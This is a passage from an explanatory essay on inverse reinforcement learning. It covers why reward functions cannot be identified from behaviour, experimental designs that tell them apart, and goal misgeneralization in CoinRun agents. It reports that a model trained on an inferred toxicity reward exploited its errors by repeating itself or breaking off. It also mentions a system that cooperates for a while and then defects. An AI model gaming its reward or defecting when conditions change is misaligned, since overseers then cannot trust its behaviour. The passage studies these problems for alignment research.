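Economists ran into this problem independently. In their dynamic discrete choice models, a person repeatedly chooses among a few options, and each option's payoff includes a random shock that the person sees but the researcher doesn't. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that if the shocks average zero and follow a standard distribution (the Gumbel distribution), the person behaves exactly like a maximal causal entropy agent with α = 1. No record of states and actions could therefore show whether the randomness comes from unseen shocks, as economists assume, or from a bonus for unpredictability, as computer scientists assume.

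Kang credits two econometricians, Magnac and Thesmar, with proving in 2002 that reward functions with the same choice probabilities differ only by a potential. (Redistribution doesn't arise, because rewards in these models depend only on the state and action.) Their solution was to set the reward of one action in each state, the anchor action, to zero. All the other rewards then follow from the policy. With α = 1, the softmax gives

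log π(anchor | s) = Q(s, anchor) − V(s)

where V is the soft value of the state. Since the anchor action pays nothing, its Q-value is just the discounted value of what comes next, so

V(s) = γE[V(s′)] − log π(anchor | s)

This equation has exactly one solution. Once the observer has V, she can compute the remaining Q-values from the odds between actions, then subtract γE[V(s′)] from each Q-value to get the reward.

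For the agent that turns right 71% of the time, with α = 10, we can use the left turn as the anchor. Inside each building all actions are alike, so anchoring one of them sets l and c to zero. The only nonzero reward is then 9, for turning right. This reward function reproduces the agent's behaviour perfectly, but it also implies that the agent doesn't care about libraries and would keep turning right if the buildings changed places.

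As Kang stresses, anchoring is a normalisation and doesn't restrict the preferences the model can represent. But if the anchor's reward is only a convention, predictions about other environments depend on that convention. In the classic application, bus engine replacement, the anchor action is replacing the engine, and the model includes its payoff because a new engine has a known cost. A trained system rarely has an action whose payoff anyone knows in advance.

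Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning is designed to learn the potentials instead of fixing them. It trains a classifier to distinguish the agent's transitions from an imitator's, using a score made up of a state reward and a potential term. When the imitator is perfect and the classifier is optimal, the score equals log π(a | s), which only restates the policy. According to Kang, the reward can then be separated from the potential only if the true reward depends on the state alone, the transitions are deterministic, the states are suitably connected and covered by the data, and training reaches its exact optimum.

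### What maximum entropy settles

A reward function can have many optimal policies, as when l = c, so predicting behaviour from it requires a further rule. Maximum-entropy methods supply one by adding an entropy bonus, which gives each reward function exactly one best policy. The bonus does not narrow the choice of potentials when rewards are inferred from behaviour.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) show in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, with unlimited data, the usual entropy-based method is equivalent to finding the reward functions that make the observed behaviour most probable. Reward functions that predict the same behaviour therefore fit equally well, however much data there is. The method minimises a convex function, so a minimum is relatively easy to find, but more than one reward function can reach it.

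They also prove that, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. However, they count error in each direction according to how sharply the fit worsens along it, so the result does not show that the method recovers the true reward. Suppose the unknowns at the junction are the library's reward l and its entrance fee f. The library road is worth 9l − f, so raising l by 1 and f by 9 leaves the fit unchanged, and an error in that direction adds nothing to the measured error, however large it is.

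### Selection rules compared

The table compares selection rules for an optimal agent that always turns right, assuming that rewards depend only on the state and lie between −1 and 1. The second column gives each rule's result for the original junction. The third gives the result when the junction also has a road, which the agent never takes, to a park where the reward is p per step.

| Rule | Two roads | Three roads |
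|---|---|---|
| Largest margin, penalty λ = 6 | l = 1, c = −1 | l = 1, c = p = 0 |
| Uniform prior | All pairs with l ≥ c, equally likely | All triples with l largest, equally likely |
| Average of the feasible set | l = 0.33, c = −0.33 | l = 0.5, c = p = −0.25 |
| Shortest description | "1 in the library" or "−1 in the café" | "1 in the library" |
| No choice | l ≥ c | l ≥ c and l ≥ p |

Ng and Russell's heuristic adds up, over all states, the observed action's lead over the best alternative. It then subtracts a penalty λ for each unit of reward, positive or negative, because small rewards seem simpler. For two roads, the total is

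9(l − c) − λ(|l| + |c|)

If λ is below 9, the best choice is l = 1 and c = −1. If λ is above 9, the best choice is zero everywhere, which is the kind of answer Ng and Russell wanted to avoid. The heuristic assumes that the agent's choices make a big difference to the agent. This is plausible for an expert demonstrating a task, but less so for a system nobody understands.

The inferred rewards depend on which alternatives are available. With the third road added, the agent's lead depends on the better of the two rejected roads. Increasing that lead requires lowering the rewards of both the café and the park, which doubles the penalty and is worthwhile only if λ is below 4.5. At λ = 6, adding the park therefore raises the café's reward from the lowest possible value to zero, although the agent has done nothing to suggest that it minds the café less.

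A prior over rewards makes the observer's assumptions explicit and lets her measure her uncertainty. In the Bayesian approach that Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007, she assigns a probability to every reward function in advance and updates it as she watches the agent. With a uniform prior and an optimal agent, she is then 75% confident that l is positive. If a park worth 0.5 opens, she predicts a 44% chance that the agent will still go to the library.

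However, data can't correct the prior's preference between reward functions that predict the same behaviour. If a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 0.1 turns right 71% of the time, unlimited data fix l − c at 1 but leave l + c as uncertain as the prior made it. The posterior also depends on the assumed behavioural model. If the observer assumes β = 0.1 and the agent never turns left, her posterior moves towards l = 1 and c = −1, the largest difference the limits allow.

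With a uniform prior and an optimal agent, the posterior mean is the average of the feasible set. Someone who must act on the agent's behalf has good reason to use this average. A policy's value is linear in the rewards, so the policy that is best for the average reward function also has the highest average value across the set. That person should send the agent to the park worth 0.5, because the library averages only 0.33. The average is much worse for predicting where the agent would go by itself. It implies that the agent will certainly choose the park, when the probability is only 56%.

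The average also depends on how the observer limits the size of the rewards. If she requires l² + c² to be at most 1, instead of limiting each reward separately, the average moves to 0.30 and −0.30. If she allows for agents that minimise reward, every pair becomes feasible and the average is zero, which describes an agent with no preference. More rejected options raise the average for the library, to 0.5 with three roads and 0.8 with nine. This is reasonable if the rewards are independent, since an option chosen from a larger set is probably better. But an observer who counted every table in the café as a separate option with an independent reward would raise the average for no good reason.

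Choosing the reward function with the shortest description would always select "zero everywhere". The observer can exclude it by assuming that the agent strictly prefers the library. With two roads, "1 in the library" and "−1 in the café" are then about equally short, but they make different predictions. If a park worth zero opens, an agent with the first reward function still goes to the library, while one with the second is indifferent between the library and the park. If the park was there from the start and the agent never went, only "1 in the library" fits.

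Skalse and Abate explain when a preference for simplicity is justified. Suppose the true reward function belongs to a set of simple functions with probability at least 1 − δ, and the observer always picks a member of that set if one fits. If all members that fit the same behaviour are equivalent, she gets an equivalent of the true reward function with at least that probability. At the junction, the set could contain just "1 in the library" and "1 in the café", and a single right turn would be enough to choose between them. The same argument works for sparse reward functions, which are zero almost everywhere.

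The justification is therefore a claim about which objectives agents tend to have, and it has to hold for the kind of agent in question. It also requires a language in which to measure simplicity. For Hubinger and colleagues' maze agent, "reach something red" is probably shorter in terms of the pixels the agent sees, while "reach a door" may be shorter in terms of the program that generates the mazes. The observer's choice of language would determine which one she expected the agent to pursue when the doors were blue. (Armstrong and Mindermann's objection to simplicity is a separate one, since it concerns planners and rewards together.)

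Returning the whole feasible set adds no assumptions beyond the behavioural model and the limits on rewards. The observer can still predict the agent's choice when every reward function in the set implies the same one. If both roads become one step longer, for example, the values fall to 8.1l and 8.1c, and the agent should still prefer the library if l is greater than c. If only the library road becomes longer, the choice depends on the reward function. With l = 2 and c = 1 the library is still better, but with l = 1 and c = 0.95 the café is better, at 8.55 to 8.1. Both pairs fit the original behaviour, although the first exceeds the limit in the table. The observer can then say only that she doesn't know, which is accurate but of little use to someone deciding whether to deploy the system.

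### A distribution over a language model's objectives

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) applied the Bayesian approach to language models in *The Alignment Auditor*. They fine-tuned models with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters to produce less toxic text, then tried to infer the reward behind the change. The true reward came from an existing toxicity classifier, so they could check their results.

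They treated each prompt as a state and the whole completion, about 20 tokens long, as a single action. The reward was a weighted sum of features of the completion, taken from the model's own internal representation of the text. They began with a normal distribution centred on zero for every weight. For each prompt, they generated one completion with the fine-tuned model and one with the original, and treated the pair as a choice in favour of the first:

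P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(R(first) − R(second))))

The design removes many ties between reward functions in advance, because there are no later steps for potential shaping to act on, the reward can't depend on the prompt, and the fixed constant α sets the scale, which rules out rescaling. The design also assumes a choice set, since the fine-tuned model was never given the original model's completion as an option.

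Bou and colleagues split the pairs into five equal rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. The inferred reward separated toxic from non-toxic text fairly well, with an average gap of 1.3 standard deviations for a model with 1 billion parameters and 1.8 for one with 8 billion. On a second task, on helpfulness, it picked the right completion in about 73% of pairs for both sizes. The reward was also more uncertain for completions further from the training data, and the correlation between its variance and that distance was 0.989.

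They then used the mean of the posterior as a reward for training the original model. After two or more rounds of inference, this reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did. After only one round, the model learned to exploit errors in the inferred reward. It avoided toxic words by repeating itself, losing the topic or breaking off abruptly. This probably happened because training pushed the model towards text unlike any in the pairs, and reward functions that had fitted the pairs about equally well disagreed about such text. The results are good evidence that the later posteriors were more useful as training signals, but weaker evidence that the method would reveal an unknown objective, because the new model was trained to repeat a task on which the researchers already knew the right answer.

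Bou and colleagues also report that the posterior became much more concentrated, and they take this as direct evidence of reduced ambiguity. They measure its volume by the log determinant of its covariance matrix. In one comparison, this was −196 for single-round inference and −897 for sequential inference, although the accuracy was similar. Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in one batch or five, so if both versions used the same pairs, the difference must come from how they approximated the posterior.

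That approximation treats the weights as independent, so it can miss a dependence between them. Suppose an observer's prior for l and c has a standard deviation of 1 for each, and the agent's behaviour then fixes l − c to within 0.1. The true posterior standard deviation of l is still 0.71, but the best approximation of this kind gives 0.10. The observer would then be overconfident about how much the agent likes the library, because its behaviour shows only how much more it likes the library than the café.

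## Telling reward functions apart by changing the environment

The observer could never learn from more recordings of the same junction how much the agent likes the library for its own sake, because every remaining candidate reward function predicts the same turns there. She might learn it by changing the junction. If she adds a path from the library back to the road, the agent's decision to use or ignore it depends on rewards that made no difference before.

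### An agent that ran past the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for testing how agents handle levels they have never seen. A character starts at the far left of a level full of obstacles, and the only source of reward is a single coin at the far right. The level ends when the character takes the coin or hits an obstacle, or after 1,000 time steps.

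In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels, where "get the coin" and "go right" call for the same behaviour. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging enemies. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for something other than the training objective.

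The agent might still have been trying to reach the wall rather than to go right, since the coin had always been next to a wall. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran on through it every time. This is evidence against the wall being the goal, although the agent had never been on the far side of a wall before and may not have known how to turn back.

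The agent's critic, the part that estimates how valuable each situation is, suggested a different objective. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and across 950 images they did not discernibly change when a coin was present. Someone who looked inside the system could therefore have concluded that its goal was to reach the wall, while its behaviour suggested that the goal was to go right.

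It is less clear how completely the agent ignored the coin, because an agent that runs through a level will pick up many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. The agent got the misplaced coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, but it may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. Langosco and colleagues' agent also missed the coin a little less often than they estimated for a policy that couldn't see it.

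Langosco and colleagues' agents became much more likely to pursue the coin when just 2% of training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could later find it anywhere in the level.

Langosco and colleagues also define the behavioral objective as a Bayesian probability distribution over reward functions, given the agent's path in the new environment. They combine this with Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices to tell whether a policy is pursuing the wrong goal or has lost its skills. In a small grid, a policy that walked to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being an agent, while one that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere had a 7% probability. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over objectives is generally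 hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable.

### Ties that no experiment can break

Langosco and colleagues compare the ambiguity about their agent's goal to a distinction that Amin and Singh draw in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Ambiguity between reward functions is experimental if the functions all fit the behaviour seen so far but would lead to different behaviour in another environment. It is representational if no environment could tell them apart. The ambiguity between "get the coin" and "go right" was experimental, because moving the coin resolved it.

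Amin and Singh call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies whatever the actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. When rewards depend only on the state, two functions are equivalent exactly when one equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Amin and Singh compare choosing between equivalent functions to choosing between dollars and cents. To pick one function from each equivalent group, they rescale the rewards so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. For example, rewards of 3 in the library, 2 in the café, 1 in the park and 0 at the junction become 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

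A procedure identifies the reward function if it returns one equivalent to the true reward function whenever the true one isn't constant. The weaker ε-identification allows an error of up to ε in each state's standardised reward. Both are stricter than requiring a STARC distance of zero, which guarantees the right ordering of policies in only one environment.

### The omnipotent experimenter

Amin and Singh's omnipotent experimenter can choose any transition probabilities over a fixed set of states and actions, and she sees the agent's whole policy in each environment. The transitions don't have to follow roads, so she can make one action in the café lead to the library and another lead to the junction with probability 0.3.

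She first finds the best and worst states. Suppose the rewards are the 3, 2, 1 and 0 above, which she doesn't know. In the first experiment she pairs the café with the library and the park with the junction. In each state, one action keeps the agent there and the other moves it to the paired state. The agent stays in the library, leaves the café for the library, stays in the park and leaves the junction for the park. In the second experiment she pairs the two states it chose, the library and the park, and the two it left, the café and the junction. The agent chooses the library over the park, so the library is the best state, and the café over the junction, so the junction is the worst. With d states, each experiment halves the number of candidates, so she needs about log₂ d experiments to find the best state and at most as many again to find the worst.

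She then places every other state on the scale between them. The library and the junction become places the agent can't leave. Everywhere else it can stay put or take a gamble that sends it to the library with probability p and to the junction otherwise. If it gambles in the café, then

R(café) ≤ p · R(library) + (1 − p) · R(junction)

and if it stays, the inequality goes the other way. Each answer halves the range that contains the true value. She can run this search for all the states at once, because the policy includes a decision in each of them.

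| Experiment | Chance of the library, offered in the café | Agent's choice | Chance of the library, offered in the park | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Stays | 0.5 | Gambles |
| 2 | 0.75 | Gambles | 0.25 | Stays |
| 3 | 0.625 | Stays | 0.375 | Gambles |

After three gambles she knows the café lies between 0.625 and 0.75 and the park between 0.25 and 0.375. After ten she knows each to within 0.001. The total number of experiments grows in proportion to log(d/ε), so a thousand states (d) and an error of 0.001 (ε) require about 30 experiments.

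The discount factor doesn't affect these comparisons. Staying in the café gives a constant reward at every step, and the gamble, once taken, gives a constant expected reward, so discounting scales both totals by the same factor. The omnipotent experimenter therefore doesn't need to know the discount factor, whereas in a single environment an error of 0.01 in it could ruin the inference.

### What she has to assume

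She needs an agent that acts optimally in each environment, apart from a little noise. A Boltzmann-rational or maximal causal entropy agent would take the better option more often in each of these experiments, so she could go by the more frequent choice. A bias that affects gambles is a bigger problem. If the agent dislikes risk and won't leave the café until the chance of the library reaches 0.9, she will put the café at 0.9 instead of 2/3, and no later gamble of this kind will correct the error. She still can't tell a maximiser from a minimiser with the opposite reward function.

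To act optimally in a new environment, an agent also needs to know how that environment works. A mouse can explore a maze before the experimenter starts recording its behaviour, but a trained network with fixed weights may be unable to learn that a wall is permeable or that an action now leads somewhere else. If its designers retrain it in each environment, they need a reward function to train it on, and they may end up measuring that function instead of the network's original one. So the experimenter can't infer a network's preferences directly from its behaviour in an unfamiliar environment, because that behaviour also depends on what the network hasn't learned about its surroundings.

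The result also depends on rewards attaching to states. If rewards can attach to transitions and the discount factor is fixed, no experiment can distinguish a reward function from a version of it altered by potential shaping, because all the potentials except the starting state's cancel along any path, whatever the transition probabilities. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) attributes this observation to Ng and colleagues' 1999 paper.

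The library with an entrance fee shows how the fee escapes detection. With l = 2 and c = 1, a potential of −20 in the library gave a fee of 18 and raised the reward inside to 4. It also gives the agent a refund of 20 when it leaves. Suppose the experimenter opens a door from the library to the café:

| | Stay in the library | Leave for the café |
|---|---|---|
| Free library | 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20 | 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 |
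| Library with a fee | 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 | 2 + 20 + 0.9 × 10 = 31 |

Staying is better by 9 in both cases, so she learns nothing about the fee from the new door. Changing the discount factor would reveal the fee, but this is usually a fact about the agent that the experimenter can't alter. If she can't change it, the tie doesn't make her predictions worse.

Rewards on states alone exclude shaping terms of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) because such a term would have to be the same for every next state s′, which is possible only if Φ is constant. Rewards on state-action pairs exclude them because a reward for an action can match the average of γΦ(s′) for one set of transition probabilities, but the average changes when the probabilities do. If the agent is optimal, however, some rewards may still not be identifiable. If an action's reward is so low that no next state makes up for it, the agent never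 takes that action in any environment, and the experimenter can only put an upper limit on its reward.

### Experiments with walls and detours

Real experimenters can't send an agent from the café to a lottery, but at the junction they might be able to lengthen the library road. With l = 2, c = 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and no reward along the way, the agent still goes to the library when the road is six steps longer, because 0.9⁶ × 2 is about 1.06. With seven extra steps, the library's discounted value falls to 0.96, so the agent switches to the café. The observer learns that c/l is between 0.478 and 0.531, but this time she needs the discount factor to work that out. If she believes it is 0.89, she gets a range from 0.442 to 0.497, which leaves out the true value of 0.5.

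Amin and Singh tested an experimenter who could change a 10 by 10 grid only by building walls. A simulated agent acted optimally in the grid with a discount factor of 0.8. Its reward was 10 on one random square, 1 on five others and 0 on the rest. The experimenter had to recover the reward of every square, and her score was her largest error on any of them.

With only one maze, the experimenter had to rely on Ng and Russell's selection rule. Amin and Singh tried this with 100 random mazes and a range of penalties, and even the best combination had an error above 5. With several mazes, the feasible reward set contains only the functions that fit the behaviour in every maze. One version of the experimenter picked mazes at random. A greedy version sampled ten candidates and picked the maze that would remove the largest volume of the feasible set in the worst case. After 25 mazes, the greedy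 version had an error of 0.27 and the best random version had an error of 0.97, which the greedy version had reached after only 16 mazes. An error of 0.27 is much too small to confuse a minor reward, worth 1, with an empty square, but an error of 0.97 is almost large enough.

They also prove that an experimenter who chooses environments greedily needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible plan. Even with the walls, the experimenter still needed a version of Ng and Russell's rule to pick one of the remaining reward functions. When the penalty for large rewards reached about 1, the rule began to return zero everywhere.

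### When someone else picks the tasks

Sometimes the observer can change the agent's rewards instead of where its actions lead. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh consider a machine that works for a person on a series of tasks. The person's private reward function θ, which might reward staying healthy and obeying the law, is the same throughout, and each task adds a known reward.

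If the machine can choose the tasks, it can give every state one action that stays and another that leads to a reference state worth zero, then add a bonus or penalty for staying. If the person stays despite a penalty of 0.3 per step, the state is worth at least 0.3 to them. A binary search over these amounts finds the reward θ to within ε in a number of tasks proportional to log(1/ε), however many states there are. It also recovers the scale of θ, because the person's reward and the penalties are in the same units. With a trained system, nobody knows in advance how a penalty of 0.3 compares with the system's own reward.

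In the other version, the machine has no say in the tasks, and an adversary may choose them. It proposes a policy for each one. If the person would lose more than ε by it, this counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates what to do. The machine keeps an ellipsoid of candidate reward functions and acts on the one at the centre. Every mistake rules out the half of the ellipsoid on one side of a cut through the centre, and the machine draws the smallest ellipsoid around the rest. Amin and colleagues prove that the number of mistakes is at most

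2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d / ε)

where d is the number of states minus one. They also prove that an adversary can force any method to make a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to d log(1/ε).

With 11 states and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 1,065 mistakes in an endless series of tasks. The machine may still never learn θ. If every task is the same, one demonstration is enough for the machine to do that task perfectly, but it provides no information about other tasks. Limiting the number of mistakes is often enough for predicting behaviour, but the bound doesn't specify when they will happen, and an observer of a trained system might find that one of them is the system's first harmful action.

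### When two environments are enough

For a noisy agent, two environments can do the work of the omnipotent experimenter's thirty. Cao and colleagues assume maximal causal entropy, rewards on state-action pairs and a known entropy weight. In one environment, the policy leaves one unknown per state, its value. A second environment with the same reward function brings in a second set of unknown values, but the observer now has two expressions for each reward, and they must be equal:

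α log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = α log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)]

There is one such equation for each state and action. If these equations determine v₁ and v₂ up to a constant, they also determine the reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments that allows this "value-distinguishing".

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns the condition into one that a computer can check. The coefficients of the unknown values form a matrix with one row for each state-action pair and two columns for each state. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank of this matrix, the number of independent equations, is one less than twice the number of states.

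The original junction has three states, so the required rank is 5. Swapping the café and the library gives a second environment, but the rank is only 4. The swap shows whether the agent likes the library or just turning right. It doesn't reveal the reward at the junction, because the agent spends one step there whatever it does. If the second environment also has a path from the library back to the junction, the rank is 5 and two environments are enough.

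Watching the agent in the same environment at two discount factors can also be enough, but it isn't here, where the rank is again 4. A second discount factor helps only if the agent's actions have enough influence on where it goes.

Rolland and colleagues prove that observing an agent in any number of environments cannot reveal its rewards for exogenous variables, which change over time without any influence from the agent. Suppose the weather at the junction is sometimes sunny and sometimes rainy. An agent that loves rain and one that hates it will make the same choices as long as neither can affect the weather. If they later get a machine that makes rain, they will use it differently. The omnipotent experimenter avoids this problem only because she can let the agent control the weather.

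Rolland and colleagues also warn that the rank is very sensitive to small errors in the transition probabilities. A slightly wrong estimate can make two dependent equations look independent, and the observer will then think she has identified a reward when she hasn't.

### Choosing where to look next

The observer can use these results to check whether a given set of environments is enough, but not to choose which to try first when demonstrations are hard to obtain. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) consider an observer with a fixed list of environments and a limited number of demonstrations. They assume a maximal causal entropy agent with a known entropy weight, whose reward is a weighted sum of known features.

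One way to measure how much an environment can reveal about the reward is by how much a slight change in the reward would change the agent's policy there. A reward change that leaves the policy the same, such as potential shaping or a new reward in a place the agent can't reach, can't be detected in that environment. The observer first tries each environment in turn. Once she has a rough estimate of the reward, she always picks the environment that would reveal most about the part of the reward she knows least about.

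Villin and colleagues prove that after this warm-up, her loss from planning with the inferred reward, in the worst environment on the list, shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The rate doesn't depend on the length of the list. For environments that aren't on the list, there is an extra error from parts of the reward that no listed environment reveals, and more demonstrations don't reduce it.

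One test used ten random environments with 20 states each for training, then measured the worst loss across 1,000 new ones. The table gives 100 times that loss. In the first column, the training environments all differed from one another to a similar degree. In the second, some were near-duplicates and others were unusual.

| Method | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
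| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Copying the policy from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Inferring the reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

The original case for inferring rewards was that a reward function transfers to new situations and a policy doesn't. In the last two rows, copying the agent transferred better than inferring its reward when the observer had seen only one environment, and the inferred reward did better only when it came from several. The version without a warm-up also beat the version with a warm-up, which the proof covers. Villin and colleagues accept that their warm-up is too cautious.

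In a second test, with 100 random mazes, active choice without a warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. In these mazes the agent wandered evenly, which showed that it had no preference among the squares it could reach. Both tests used small simulated worlds and agents that behaved exactly as the observer assumed.

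### Every experiment as a definition

Harris proposed defining perfect inverse reinforcement learning by unlimited experiments, like those of the omnipotent experimenter. His definition keeps only the objectives consistent with what the agent does in every possible environment. In his first version, in the discussion under *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, he called these the agent's mesa-objectives. He called objectives behavioral if they were consistent with some smaller set of environments, which is all a real observer can try.

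His reason was that a mesa-objective should be a stable fact about the agent, but the set of objectives that fit its behaviour depends on which experiments are run. Suppose an agent's behaviour fits objectives X, Y and Z, and it then does badly at X in a new environment. It may be less competent there, or X may never have been its objective. Only the full set of experiments would rule X out.

Harris later wrote that he had the definitions backwards because he had wrongly assumed that an agent's actions can't conflict with its mesa-objective. A person whose goal is happiness may still often do things that don't maximise it, in which case an objective that fits everything they do can't be happiness. He now used the full set of experiments to define the behavioral objective, which also matched the phrase "perfect inverse reinforcement learning" better. He redefined a mesa-objective as something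 an agent pursues across a specified range of environments.

The second version is better, because a behavioral objective is by definition the objective that the behaviour indicates. It also covers a system that cooperates for a while and then defects, since "every possible environment" includes those where it defects. Harris's new account of the mesa-objective is further from Hubinger and colleagues' original definition, the objective a system uses in its own search. Another participant had asked that a mesa-objective be some function of the model's internal features, but neither of Harris's versions includes this requirement.

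Harris also noticed that the only reward function consistent with every experiment may be a constant one. For example, a toy car that always turns right seems to prefer the library when the library is on the right, and the café when the buildings change places. If rewards depend on states, and l and c are the rewards for the library and the café, the first experiment implies l ≥ c and the second implies c ≥ l, so l = c. Other experiments show that every other state has the same reward too. A constant reward seems a good answer for a toy car, and a better one than an objective of turning right. Harris points out that a constant reward could also result from a system that coherently pursues one goal in some environments and a different goal in others.

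Unfortunately, it can also come from an agent that makes a single mistake. Suppose an agent values the junction at 0, the café at 1 and the library at 2, and acts on this in every experiment except one, where it chooses the café over the library. Write j for the junction's reward. The observer has these three results, among others:

- c ≥ l, from the mistake
- 0.6l + 0.4j ≥ c, because the agent leaves the café for a 60% chance of the library
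- l ≥ j, because it prefers the library to the junction

The first two give 0.6l + 0.4j ≥ l, so j ≥ l. Adding the third gives l = j. The second then gives l ≥ c, so all three rewards are equal. The gambles that let the experimenter measure the café's reward precisely also let one wrong choice distort the whole inferred reward function. Every person, and probably every trained network, would make such a mistake in some possible environment, so a strict version of the definition would give nearly everything a constant objective.

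One remedy is to restrict the environments. Harris suggests running every experiment within a chosen range and checking whether any non-constant reward function fits the agent's behavior. For the CoinRun agent, both "get the coin" and "go right" would fit if every level had the coin at the end. A wider range would rule out "get the coin" but not "go right", provided that the agent never got stuck. The answer therefore depends on the range, and a participant in the discussion doubted that any chosen set of variations would capture the changes that matter in the real world. Another remedy is to allow the agent some loss in each environment, or to assume a form of noise. This requires the same stipulations as in a single environment.

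Harris's definition answers the forum commenter's question about ties, one of three. For an optimal agent with rewards on states, it leaves only the reward function's scale and an added constant undetermined. With rewards on transitions and a fixed discount factor, it also leaves potentials undetermined, but these don't affect any prediction. The definition assumes an answer to the commenter's question about optimality, as Harris acknowledged when he listed an optimal policy among his conditions.

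It also assumes a fixed set of states and actions, along with a boundary between the agent and its environment. This assumption is less demanding for an optimal agent than it was at a single junction. Amin and Singh's algorithm uses only two actions, and the experimenter can make any others duplicates of those two, so it doesn't matter how many doors she counts. She must still be sure that the agent knew about both actions.
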